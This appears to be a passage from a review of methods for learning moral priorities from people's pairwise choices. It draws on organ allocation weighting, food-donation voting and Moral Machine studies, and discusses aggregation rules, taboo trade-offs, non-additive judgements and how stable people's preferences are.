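The committee's views did not determine every weight. In an informal poll in 2020, ten of fifteen members wanted no priority for past donors, since donating a kidney doesn't cause lung disease. The final score still gave past donors five points, after OPTN had consulted its other committees on treating donors alike across organs. OPTN repeated the exercise for kidneys, as Larkin (2022) describes in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*.

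### How the lung weights changed

The score came into use in March 2023. That September, OPTN changed it to help candidates with blood type O, who can accept lungs only from type O donors. In October 2025, the committee was discussing further help for them (OPTN, 2025). But the Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, had found that more lungs were going to patients out of the order set by the score, and OPTN's board told the committee to deal with this first.

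OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) reports that on 20 November 2025 the board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent and reduce all the others in proportion. The maximum for blood type, which type O candidates receive, fell from 5 points to 4.72. The change took effect in May 2026 and expires after a year unless the board adopts it permanently.

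The change was larger than the new weights suggest, because the board also replaced the rating scale for distance. For two otherwise identical candidates, one 400 nautical miles from the donor hospital and the other 1,000, the extra distance now lowers the farther candidate's score by 9 points, up from 1.25 under the old formulas. If the nearer candidate is expected to live 100 days without a transplant, the farther one now ranks higher only if expected to live fewer than about 28 days, compared with about 88 before.

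The board made the change because it expected shorter distances and fewer hospitals at the top of each list to make the order easier to follow. The evidence for urgency was weak. According to OPTN's summary of the board meeting (2025), out-of-order allocation of lungs was already falling towards its earlier level, and the short timetable had limited the modelling. The committee had listed a short-term trial of more points for efficiency among four options (OPTN, 2025), but its members unanimously opposed the board's change, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group.

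During the public consultation, which ran into July 2026, the director of a tissue-matching laboratory told OPTN that he could find no modelling for patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. The trade publication Respiratory Therapy reports a modelling study from Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, which found that giving distance more weight pushes patients with hard-to-match features, such as blood type O, further down the list.

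### Who takes part and who can overrule the weights

The respondents in the kidney study had no known stake in the exchange. The participants in the food study had a stake in how the food was allocated, but they didn't include the people who eat it. Lee and colleagues explain that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for these clients, who generally don't know how the food reaches them, so staff at the recipient organizations spoke for them. Nearly all the participants in the food study were white.

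Anybody could take part in the lung exercise, but the OPTN minutes of 15 October 2020 show that 44 per cent of participants were professionals at transplant hospitals and 31 per cent were patients, a group that included relatives and donors. Only about ten people were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients lived near Washington because a committee member there had encouraged them to participate. The mix of participants mattered because staff of the organizations that recover organs from donors gave much more weight than others to efficiency and to past donors.

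Only the food study let people compare the weights inferred from their choices with the weights they had stated. Participants in the kidney study never saw the scores their choices produced. In the lung exercise, the committee could see how its stated weights affected sample lists of patients and revise the weights, but most members of the public had finished taking part by then.

In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, nobody could override the algorithm. At 412 Food Rescue, the system would show a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients, with each group's average ranking of them, and the dispatcher would decide. Almost all the participants welcomed this, because a dispatcher may know things that the eight features leave out. One staff member gave the example of a recipient that loves peaches and bakes pies with them. The dispatcher's own priorities would also still affect who gets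 food. The test on past donations did not include that effect, because it always followed the algorithm.

For lungs, a review board can raise an individual candidate's points on any criterion except efficiency. The weights passed from the public to the committee and then to the board of directors, and the committee and the board could each change the weights they received. Hospitals and organ recovery organizations have no such authority, but they prompted the board of directors to change the weights for everyone by giving lungs to patients out of order.

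## Combining many people's weights into one rule

412 Food Rescue kept a separate model for each participant and combined their outputs by vote for every donation. In the kidney study, Freedman and colleagues pooled all participants' answers and fitted one model to them. A designer can also fit a model to each person and average the weights. These three methods can give different verdicts from the same answers.

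### Where the methods disagree

Suppose three people's models score an option and its alternative. The option scores 0.1 higher than the alternative in two of the models and 1.0 lower in the third. If each model counts as one vote, the option wins two to one. Averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the scores, because each score is a weighted sum. The average difference is (0.1 + 0.1 − 1.0) / 3, or about −0.27, so the option loses.

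A pooled model is fitted to everyone's choices instead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, two of these people would choose the option 52 per cent of the time and the third 27 per cent. If all three answer equally often, the option gets 44 per cent of the pooled choices. Because that is less than half, a model that fits this case exactly will reject the option.

Pooling doesn't always agree with averaging. Nobody can choose an option less than 0 per cent of the time, so extreme opposition has a limited effect on pooled choices but an unlimited effect on an average:

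| The three score differences | One vote each | Average of the weights | Pooled choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1, 0.1, −1.0 | accept (2 to 1) | reject (−0.27) | reject (44%) |
| 2, 2, −5 | accept (2 to 1) | reject (−0.33) | accept (59%) |

Averaging lets one strong preference outweigh two weak ones. Whether this is good depends partly on whether the −1.0 really reflects a stronger preference.

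### Comparing strength between people

Choices determine the size of a person's weights only relative to the noise in their answers, so the third person might care no more than the other two but answer ten times as consistently. Averaging the weights would then give the third person more influence for being consistent. People may answer more consistently about things they care about, but they also do so when they are paying attention or applying a simple rule, such as always saving the larger group.

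A designer could rescale everyone's weights to the same overall size before averaging. That is a decision to give people equal influence, and it doesn't measure how much they care. The result would also depend on the units of the features.

Voting avoids the problem by counting only which option each person prefers, but two people with a slight preference can then outvote one with a serious objection.

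We could also multiply people's benefits instead of adding them, a rule included in the family that Pardeshi and colleagues study. Suppose one policy gives two people benefits of 5 and 1, and another gives them 2 and 3. The first policy has the higher sum (6 against 5) and the second has the higher product (6 against 5). If we multiply the second person's numbers by ten, the second policy now has the higher sum (32 against 15), but the ranking by product stays the same (60 against 50). But a product requires a zero point for each person, and we can infer only the differences between options from choices.

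### A vote among 1.3 million models

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues combined averaging with voting in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They fitted a separate model to each of the 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors in their data, using 23 features and Thurstone's choice rule. A car could not run 1.3 million models in the split second before a crash, so they averaged the weights beforehand into a single summary model.

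Noothigattu and colleagues then treated the summary model as an electorate. Because its scores include random noise, the model gives each possible ranking of the options a probability, which they read as the share of voters who hold that ranking. A voting rule can then choose a winner. In ordinary elections, different rules can choose different winners. The Borda count gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot, and Copeland's rule scores an option by how many others it beats by a majority. They proved that almost any reasonable rule gives the same result with their summary model.

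The proof uses a property called swap-dominance. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B swapped. With three options, for example, the order A, C, B must be at least as common as B, C, A. In the summary model, an option with a higher average score always swap-dominates one with a lower score. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalizes an option for moving up a ballot, must then choose the highest-scoring option or put it in a tie for first place. The car can therefore compute one weighted sum for each option and take the highest, instead of holding an election.

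However, this vote doesn't undo the averaging, because the simulated voters all have the average weights and differ only by noise. In the three-person example, the summary score is −0.27, so most of the simulated voters would reject an option that two of the three real people favour.

To see how much the averaging lost, Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choices with the Borda winners among rankings sampled from the individual models. Over 3,000 test dilemmas, the two agreed 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two options and 95.1 per cent when there were ten. Both sides of the comparison come from fitted models, so these figures don't measure how well the system predicts people's choices. They also don't compare averaging with one firm vote per person, because the sampled rankings include each person's noise, and someone with a slight preference votes the other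 way almost half the time. With two options, the test therefore compares averaged weights with pooled choices. Those two methods agree in the three-person example, but the vote goes the other way.

The individual models may also be inaccurate. In simulations with 20 voters, ten features and five options, models fitted to 30 comparisons per voter gave the same winner as the true weights 84.3 per cent of the time. Moral Machine visitors made only 14 comparisons on average. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. Cancellation is less certain for visitors whose answers all fit one simple rule, because maximum likelihood sets no limit on their weights and a few extreme weights can move an average.

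*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) found a larger gap between methods on Moral Machine data. In approval voting, each voter approves one or more options and the option with the most approvals wins. This method made the same decision as a single model fitted to the combined data in 84 per cent of rounds.

### Voting with imperfect models

The food donation system has few voters and no emergency, so it can use every participant's model, and the choice of voting rule matters. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which rules are likely to give the same result from predicted rankings as from people's true rankings. They assumed that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of the true one, and that each pair of options in the wrong order makes a prediction less likely by a constant factor. Under this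 assumption, predictions often swap two neighbouring options but rarely swap the top and bottom ones.

They proved that the Borda count tolerates such errors. If two options' average Borda scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors will reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. This protection does not extend to rules such as Copeland's, which follow the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking.

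Suppose, for example, that 1,000 voters rank ten options. 600 of them rank X first and Y second, while the other 400 rank Y first and X last. The models that predict these rankings order neighbouring options correctly 80 per cent of the time and almost never confuse first with last. About 480 predicted rankings then put X above Y and 520 put Y above X, so X loses its true majority of 60 per cent. The errors don't change the result of the Borda count, which puts Y ahead of X either way, by 8,400 points to 5,400 on the true rankings. However, this stable result passes over the option that 60 per cent of the voters rank first.

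The winner under the Borda count can also depend on options that lose. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example in which half the voters rank five options in the order X, U, V, Y, W and the other half in the order Y, W, X, U, V. X wins, but if U and V are removed, Y wins. This could matter for food donations if the list of available recipients changes from one donation to the next.

Kahng and colleagues chose the Borda count for the food system partly because it is easy to explain. Their theorem assumes that the errors in different people's models are independent. If all the models lack a feature that most participants care about, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more voters will not help.

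### When a pooled model overrules everyone

Pooling everyone's choices requires no model of any individual, but a pooled model that builds its scores from features can rank B above A even when every voter prefers A. The Borda count never does this. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks options in the same order as the Borda count if every option has its own score.

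Suppose a survey asks 100 people to compare three kidney patients. Patient A is 40 and has waited a year, B is 50 and has waited a year, and C is 60 and has just joined the list. Sixty people give a weight of 1 to each decade of youth and 4 to each year of waiting, so they rank the patients A, B, C. The other forty ignore waiting time and favour older patients, with a weight of −1 per decade of youth, so they rank the patients C, B, A.

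Every pair then splits 60 to 40 in favour of the younger patient. B has waited a year longer than C, but gets no more support against C than A gets against B without any extra waiting. The best pooled fit therefore gives waiting a weight of zero and each decade of youth a weight of about 0.27. Suppose a fourth patient is 70 and has waited six months. All 100 people would choose this patient over C, sixty because they think the waiting outweighs the extra decade of age and forty because they prefer the older patient. The pooled model still favours C, who is younger, because it gives waiting no weight.

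In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that this can happen even when the survey includes the pair on which everyone agrees. They were studying how developers train language models on human preferences, but the result applies to any additive model fitted in this way, and to a wide range of fitting methods besides the Bradley-Terry model. The fitted model can also contradict the majority's ranking when other weights would reproduce it exactly.

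If the individual models are right, averaging their weights can't overrule a unanimous preference, because when everyone's score difference favours the same option, so does the average. In the kidney example, the average weights are 0.2 per decade of youth and 2.4 per year of waiting, which favour the 70-year-old.

Ge and colleagues propose a rule that builds a ranking from the top down. For each position, it considers the options that an additive model could place there without violating a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the best Copeland score. The rule respects unanimous preferences and consistent majorities, but it assumes that an additive model could reproduce each person's ranking.

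Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption. They allow each option a small correction to its weighted sum and look for the smallest corrections that would satisfy both requirements. A new option has no correction, so they also developed a version that penalizes the weights themselves for contradicting people. On one real dataset, the resulting weights violated unanimous or majority preferences about 16 per cent less often than those from an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. They also report a 2026 result by Hollender and Kraiczy that adding squares and products of features, up to any fixed degree, doesn't remove the problem.

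### Minorities

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, object to averaging because it gives minorities less than their share. They imagine a population of two groups, each with identical members. They represent each group's weights as an arrow of length 1 and measure disagreement by the angle between the arrows. At 90 degrees the groups disagree about half of all randomly generated cases, and at 180 degrees they disagree about all of them. The averaged weights form an arrow between the two, closer to the majority's. For a minority of 30 per cent, their formula gives these results:

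| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputed cases the minority wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30° | 17% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority gets close to its share when the groups nearly agree, and much less when the outcome matters most to it. This is a weak argument for voting case by case, since the majority would then win every dispute. In a real population, someone in the minority on one case may be in the majority on another, which reduces the problem under either method. Feffer and colleagues accept that their groups are a simplification but argue that the problem remains when members of a group differ.

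The result is worse if people misreport their weights to influence the average. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average matches its own true weights. Feffer and colleagues prove that in any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly opposed and similar in size, no stable outcome exists. Moral Machine visitors had little reason to misreport, but people would have a reason to if their answers controlled real cars. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) raises the same concern and adds that some people might vote several times.

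Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean removes an individual's incentive to exaggerate. In the two-group case, however, the median is the majority's weight, so the minority loses every dispute. If one person is chosen at random and that person's weights are used, nobody gains by lying, and the minority wins 30 per cent of disputes on average. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else, which is a serious objection when lives are at stake. Feffer and colleagues also recommend discussion among the people affected, and doubt that any formula can reconcile values that really conflict.

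Proportional voting rules consider a series of decisions as a whole, so a group that has often lost gains influence over later decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* compared five such rules with approval voting and the combined model in its Moral Machine experiment. The five rules agreed with approval voting and with the combined model less often than those two agreed with each other.

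Any of these methods also requires deciding who counts as a voter. Noothigattu and colleagues gave every visitor equal weight, so countries with many visitors had more influence. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* treats each country as one voter, whatever its population.

People may also have views about fairness between groups, but asking them to judge dilemmas one at a time is a poor way to learn those views. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) give the example of someone who wants a rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately. Which option this person favours in one case depends on what the rule does in all the others, and a pairwise comparison doesn't include that information. They prove that some priorities like this cannot be detected from pairwise comparisons, however many the researcher collects.

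## When considerations do not simply add up

Kim and colleagues' hierarchical model, the lung score and the summary model of 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors all add up weighted features. A model is additive if each feature contributes the same amount whatever the values of the others. If a year on the waiting list adds 0.3 to a patient's score, it adds 0.3 for a young mother and for an old man who lives alone. In a plain weighted sum, the tenth year of waiting also adds as much as the first. Because only the total matters, a large enough gain on one feature can make up for any loss on another.

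Moral judgements can depart from this in several ways:

| Pattern | Example | What the model would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Having dependants counts, but two count no more than one | A yes-or-no feature instead of a number |
| Diminishing returns | The first five years of life gained matter more than the next five | A curved scale, such as a logarithm |
| Cancelling | Crossing on red counts against an adult but not against a child | An interaction between age and the signal |
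| Refusal to trade | No tax cut could justify a death | A rule that no finite weight can express |

Thresholds and diminishing returns are easy to handle once a researcher knows about them. If the researcher recodes dependants as "none" or "some", or replaces years of life with their logarithm, the contributions add up again. The lung score already has a curved scale for urgency. When one consideration cancels another, the model needs an extra weight for the combination, because recoding a single feature doesn't help. Refusal to trade one consideration for another is even harder to model. A huge weight on deaths can reproduce it in the cases a study includes, but a large enough tax cut would still outweigh a death in the model.

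### Taboo trade-offs

Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues (2018), in *Taboo trade-off aversion*, imagine someone who would pay €20 to avoid the hour-long round trip to a friend's home. The friend offers to travel instead, for €20. The offer is worth considering on these figures, but most people would dislike it and many would be offended. Psychologists call a trade taboo when it gives up something sacred, such as friendship or human life, for something secular, such as money. The reverse trade, such as spending money to save a life, is not taboo.

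Chorus and colleagues add a penalty to the usual weighted sum:

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + τI

Each β is a weight and each x is a change from the current situation. The indicator I is 1 if the option makes something sacred worse and something secular better, and 0 otherwise. The penalty τ is a kind of interaction, because it depends on two features at once. Because τ is finite, the model describes people who dislike a taboo trade but will accept it if the benefits are large enough.

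They fitted the model to the votes of the 99 Dutch car commuters whom Martinho and colleagues later sorted into classes. Nine of the sixteen transport schemes offered lower taxes or shorter journeys in exchange for more deaths or injuries. The estimated penalty for such a trade was −0.44, compared with −0.57 for twenty extra minutes of travel a day. Including the penalty also changed the other weights. The value of one fewer death a year fell from about six minutes of every commuter's day to just under five, because part of the apparent weight on lives had come from a dislike of the trade itself.

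The evidence for the penalty is weak, however. It was statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, which assumes in advance that the penalty can't be positive, and adding it hardly improved the model's fit. The commuters did not rate taboo choices as more difficult than other choices with trade-offs. The scheme with the most taboo trades, which lowered tax and travel time but raised deaths and injuries, won 29 per cent support, whereas the additive model predicted 21 per cent and the model with the penalty predicted 24. When Chorus and colleagues let the penalty vary between people, its average was more clearly negative, at −0.65, but its standard deviation was 1.53. If the penalty followed a bell curve, about a third of commuters would be attracted to taboo trades, but this result is more likely to come from the assumed shape than from commuters' actual preferences.

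Adding penalties to a model can substantially change the estimated rate at which people trade money for lives. In a larger study, *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) analysed 9,912 choices by 708 Dutch adults between health insurance policies that differed in patient deaths and monthly premiums. In the additive model, saving 1,000 lives was worth €1.98 a month. In the model with penalties, it was worth €0.57, plus a fixed €20.26 to avoid the policy with more deaths when that policy cut premiums below their current level. When the fixed amount applies, the second model therefore implies that people would pay €20.83 a month to save 1,000 lives. The two models imply the same payment at about 14,000 lives.

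The model with penalties fitted these choices significantly better, but moral discomfort is only one possible reason. The policies had two features, so the penalty always fell on the cheaper policy with more deaths. Somebody who chose mainly by which policy had fewer deaths, with little regard for how many fewer, would produce much the same pattern without finding any trade taboo. Smeele and colleagues also divided respondents into classes and set the penalty to zero wherever it was significantly positive, so the results for the classes could not count against their hypothesis. In a second experiment, on organ transplants, they found no significant average penalty.

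Being averse to a trade-off is different from refusing to make it. A person who always saves the most lives, whatever the cost, has no meaningful rate of exchange between lives and money. An additive model will still produce a rate if the researcher pools that person's answers with other people's.

### Correcting a utility model with a neural network

Chorus and colleagues knew which interaction they were looking for. The Moral Machine has more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions alone, and a researcher can't tell in advance which of them matter. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed a method for finding the important ones, using 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians.

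They started with the hybrid utility model from their 2019 paper, which has 22 weights for the types of character, swerving and crossing illegally. On this larger dataset, it predicted 75.6 per cent of choices in held-out dilemmas. A neural network given the same information, with more than 3,000 adjustable parameters, predicted 76.8 per cent. The network did worse than the utility model on small samples, but its advantage on large ones meant that the utility model was making systematic errors.

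For comparison, predicting each answer from a table of what most people chose in each dilemma is right 80.4 per cent of the time. This is an upper bound for any model that makes the same prediction for everybody, but it is too high, because the table was built from the same answers it is used to predict. If only one person had answered a dilemma, for example, the table would simply contain that person's answer, and the prediction would always be right.

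The usual way to improve a model is to look at the cases where it misses the data by most. Agrawal and colleagues explain why this works badly in a large dataset. On average,

(data − model)² = (truth − model)² + variance of the noise

With millions of different dilemmas, some will have very unusual answers by accident, and these produce the largest prediction errors. The largest error in Agrawal and colleagues' data came from a dilemma in which the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The utility model predicted that 11.5 per cent of answers would be to kill the people, and the network predicted 16.8 per cent, but 99.4 per cent of the 649 answers were. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent chose to kill the people, so the models were probably right and the data wrong. Agrawal and colleagues call this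 noise, but chance could hardly produce such a figure from 649 independent answers. A recording fault or repeated answers from a few visitors seems more likely.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the utility model's predictions with the network's instead of with the data. The network learns from all the dilemmas at once, so one strange result has little effect on its predictions. Where the two models disagree, the utility model is probably missing something that it could have predicted. The "regret" in the method's name, scientific regret minimization, refers to these avoidable errors. The method works only if the network's own errors are smaller than the noise in the data, and researchers can't check this directly. Agrawal and colleagues assumed it was true once the network predicted better than the utility model.

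The utility model and the network disagreed most when a person was crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. In one such dilemma, the utility model predicted that 70 per cent of people would choose to kill the person, and the network predicted 27 per cent. The actual figure was 30 per cent. The utility model had added the penalty for crossing illegally to the penalty for swerving, and the total exceeded the difference in weight between a human and an animal. Giving every human a higher weight would fix this case but worsen predictions for dilemmas between two groups of humans, because each extra person would count for too much. Agrawal and colleagues instead added a feature that favours the human side whenever a dilemma sets humans against animals, however many there are.

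A second group of errors suggested a similar feature for young against old. These were two of the six contrasts around which the Moral Machine's designers had built their dilemmas, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six. They then repeated the comparison three times:

| Model | Features added | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid | | 75.6 |
| First revision | The six contrasts | 76.0 |
| Second revision | Further contrasts, such as doctors against other people | 76.4 |
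| Third revision | Combinations of two features, such as a contrast and the signal | 76.4 |
| Fourth revision | Combinations of three, such as a contrast, the signal and the car's course | 76.8 |
| Neural network | | 76.8 |

An automatic search did less well, reaching 75.8 per cent with 181 features. It started with all the interactions between two or three of the original features and dropped those that made no reliable difference. It could not have found the contrasts, which depend on who is in both groups at once. Agrawal and colleagues found the contrasts by reading the worst errors and grouping them by hand. In 2025, *Automated scientific minimization of regret for cognitive modeling* automated this process, using Centaur, a large model of human behaviour, to locate the errors in a simple model and a language model to write the revisions.

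When a model contains interactions, people can't read the importance of a consideration from a single weight. Agrawal and colleagues describe their final model as entirely interpretable because every feature has a name and a weight, but its more than 200 weights are easy to misread. For example, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333. This doesn't mean that visitors valued them equally, because the contrast between humans and animals has its own weight of 1.034, and further weights apply depending on the signal and the car's course.

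### Three follow-up experiments

A search through millions of decisions can turn up patterns that arose by chance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore preregistered their predictions and tested three of the patterns they had found on about 2,000 new participants from Mechanical Turk.

The first pattern concerned criminals, whom the researchers had given a separate feature because the one favouring humans over animals made the model's predictions worse when the human was a criminal. In the experiment, participants chose whether to save a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or another man. They saved the criminal less often than the others in all eighteen comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that people deny criminals the protection they give to other humans. The experiment can't establish this by itself, because an additive model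 with a low weight for criminals would predict the same result. Participants also preferred the criminal to the dog in every condition, unlike many Moral Machine visitors.

The second experiment tested additivity more directly. Suppose a boy is on one side and an old man on the other. In an additive model, adding an identical man to both sides should change nothing, because the two men cancel out. The Moral Machine data fit this prediction when the boy was crossing legally in the car's path, with 88 per cent of visitors saving his side either way. When he was crossing illegally, 64 per cent saved him when he was alone, but only 52 per cent did when the man was with him. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child who breaks the law, but not a group with an adult in it.

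In the new experiment, the four differences of this kind were between 5 and 8 points, about half their original size, and three were significant. The column labels in the paper's table of these results would reverse the effect, but the text and the original data both suggest that the labels are the wrong way round.

The third pattern was an asymmetry in blame. Some crossings had no signal, so it was unclear whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. When the car was heading for a woman and could swerve into a man, 55 per cent of participants saved her, close to the midpoint of 50 per cent between the figures for legal and illegal crossing. When it was heading for the man, 14 per cent saved him, below the midpoint of 25 per cent. The same pattern appeared with athletes and large people. All four gaps the researchers had predicted were significant, and no gaps appeared where they had predicted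 none. The results suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt only to those they already want to save.

Some of this gap would appear even in an additive model, because the logistic curve flattens near zero. For example, if 40 per cent of people saved a man who crossed legally and 10 per cent saved one who crossed illegally, a score halfway between would give 21 per cent, not 25. This probably doesn't account for the whole gap, because in the Moral Machine data the figure when there was no crossing signal was close to the one for illegal crossing.

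### What people say about their own decisions

Researchers can also ask people how they combine considerations. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Each participant discussed which features of a patient ought to count, then chose between patients in three pairs and explained their choices.

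Half of the participants described thresholds or other nonlinear effects. Three considered whether a patient had dependants, but not how many. One of these explained that the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. Others thought that time on the waiting list mattered only once it approached five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. The importance of a feature could also depend on the rest of the case. Two participants counted child dependants only if the children, or the patient, were young.

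When the features conflicted, eight participants decided by a single important one. Four gave each patient points. One of them counted three points for a patient with more dependants, more years to gain and a normal body weight, and two for a patient who had waited longer and would work more hours. This method of counting the features that favour each option is called tallying. Later, many participants chose "assign weights and add them up" as the best description of their method, but they could say only which weights were larger, not how large they were.

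Keswani and colleagues argue that these habits make linear models hard to justify. Some of the habits are only a problem of coding, such as treating dependants as yes or no. Others are incompatible with any model that gives each patient a score. One participant ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and went by years of life gained. Suppose that somebody always does this when the difference is under three years, and otherwise chooses whoever has waited longer:

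| Patient | Years waited | Years of life gained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 11 |
| C | 5 | 10 |

This person prefers A to B and B to C because the differences in waiting time are small, but prefers C to A because C has waited four years longer. No set of scores can rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

People may construct reasons after choosing, so their explanations are not direct evidence of how they decide. Each participant discussed only three pairs, and many confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. Some were undecided or changed their minds. The interviews are good evidence that people find rules like these natural, but we need to look at people's choices to tell whether they follow such rules.

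### Editing rules and a comparison rule

Some of the same researchers later built a model that can learn such rules from choices, described in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025). The model divides a decision into two steps. First, the person applies an editing rule to each feature, such as ignoring it, turning it into a yes or no, or giving less weight to each additional unit. Then the person uses a comparison rule, such as Bradley-Terry, to combine the edited features and pick a patient.

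They derive this structure from axioms about the probability of choosing one option over another:

- Swapping the order in which the options appear makes no difference.
- The probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C.
- For any option and any probability strictly between zero and one, there is some other option that it would beat with that probability.
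- If two features change, their joint effect follows from the effect of changing each one alone.

The first three axioms imply that every option has a score and that the probability of a choice depends on the difference in scores. The fourth makes the score additive, but each feature's effect on the score can still be curved or have a threshold. Logistic regression also requires every feature to have a linear effect and the choice rule to be logistic. Cousins and colleagues also offer a weaker version of the fourth axiom that allows interactions by letting chosen features change the editing rules for the others.

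Even the weaker version excludes some of the habits from the interviews. The person who ignores small differences in waiting time violates the second axiom, because their preferences form a circle, which no scores can reproduce. Tallying, which means counting the features in each patient's favour, can also produce circles. This may be why the model failed to beat its rivals on one of five simulated decision-makers, who chose by tallying.

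Cousins and colleagues tested the model on an earlier kidney study. Fifteen people in Study One had given about 383 usable answers each, and forty in Study Two about 330. They fitted a separate model to 70 per cent of each person's answers and predicted the rest, allowing one feature to change the editing rules for the others. These are the average accuracies for some of the models they compared:

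| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Editing and comparison rules | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The new model clearly outperformed logistic regression for the simulated people, whom the researchers had programmed to follow rules from the interviews, but the two models performed about equally well for real people.

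The new model and logistic regression could still give different accounts of the same person. For a participant in Study One whom Cousins and colleagues call P4, the new model was right 78 per cent of the time and logistic regression 76 per cent, a gap smaller than the variation between repeated tests. In both models, P4 cared most about dependants and drinking and hardly at all about past crimes. But in logistic regression, a second dependant has to count as much as the first. In the new model, having any dependants counted about the same whatever their number, and years of life gained mattered only when the patient had no dependants.

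These accounts are about equally accurate because they rarely make different predictions. Patients in the study were randomly assigned zero, one or two dependants, so only two ninths of the pairs had one patient with one dependant and another with two. In many of those pairs, a difference in drinking would have settled the choice anyway. To find out which account is right, a researcher would have to ask P4 to choose between patients who differ only in having one dependant or two. Agrawal and colleagues tested additivity in a similar way, by adding the same man to both sides.

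Such pairs may be rare in a test set, but they could come up often for an allocation algorithm. If a kidney exchange broke ties using the weights that logistic regression estimated for P4, it would always rank a patient with two dependants above an otherwise identical patient with one, even though P4 may have had no preference between them.

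## Whether people have stable weights to recover

Logistic regression and the model with editing rules give different accounts of P4, but both take for granted that P4 has a settled way of judging patients. The case for learning moral priorities from pairwise comparisons rests on four premises:

- People have weights, or at least some settled way of scoring the options.
- The weights stay the same over time.
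- People can always say which option they prefer.
- Their answers about single cases reveal how they want a rule to behave across all cases.

Even a good estimate of someone's weights goes out of date if those weights change. If people can't decide between two options, forcing them to choose records a preference they don't have. And if questions about single cases miss a priority, asking more of the same kind won't reveal it.

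### Whether there is a preference to measure

Survey researchers have long doubted that every answer expresses a preference, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. In 1964 the political scientist Converse found that, on several issues, the answers people gave to the same question months apart bore little relation to each other. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In other cases people construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and those depend on how the question is worded.

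Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether an answer stays the same after a delay, a rewording and a change of order before treating it as a preference. Their data are ratings of chatbot conversations and prompts, not choices in dilemmas. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Most of Guzmán and colleagues' participants were consistent in how they traded civilians' lives against soldiers'. But someone who made up a way of weighing them at the first question and stuck to it for the rest of the session would look just as consistent. Researchers have to ask the same people again on another day to find out whether the preference lasts.

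### The same question on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants saw 60 pairs of kidney patients and chose one patient from each pair. The researchers repeated six pairs in every session, reordering the patients and features to make the pairs harder to recognize.

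Nearly everybody agreed about three of the six pairs. In the larger study, participants gave their own usual answer to these at least 99 per cent of the time. They did so 86 to 88 per cent of the time for the three pairs that divided people. In one of those three, patient A would gain 25 years of life and patient B 20. A also had more elderly dependants and a normal weight, but B had waited longer and would be able to work more hours. Misclicks can't explain much of the inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice in a window and went back less than 2 per cent of the time.

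Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with five sessions, on average 45 hours apart, and analysed the 404 people who completed at least three. In each session, people made 60 comparisons between two patients described by eight features. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session. Depending on the pair, between 6 and 20 per cent of answers differed from the person's usual answer. People were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features split evenly.

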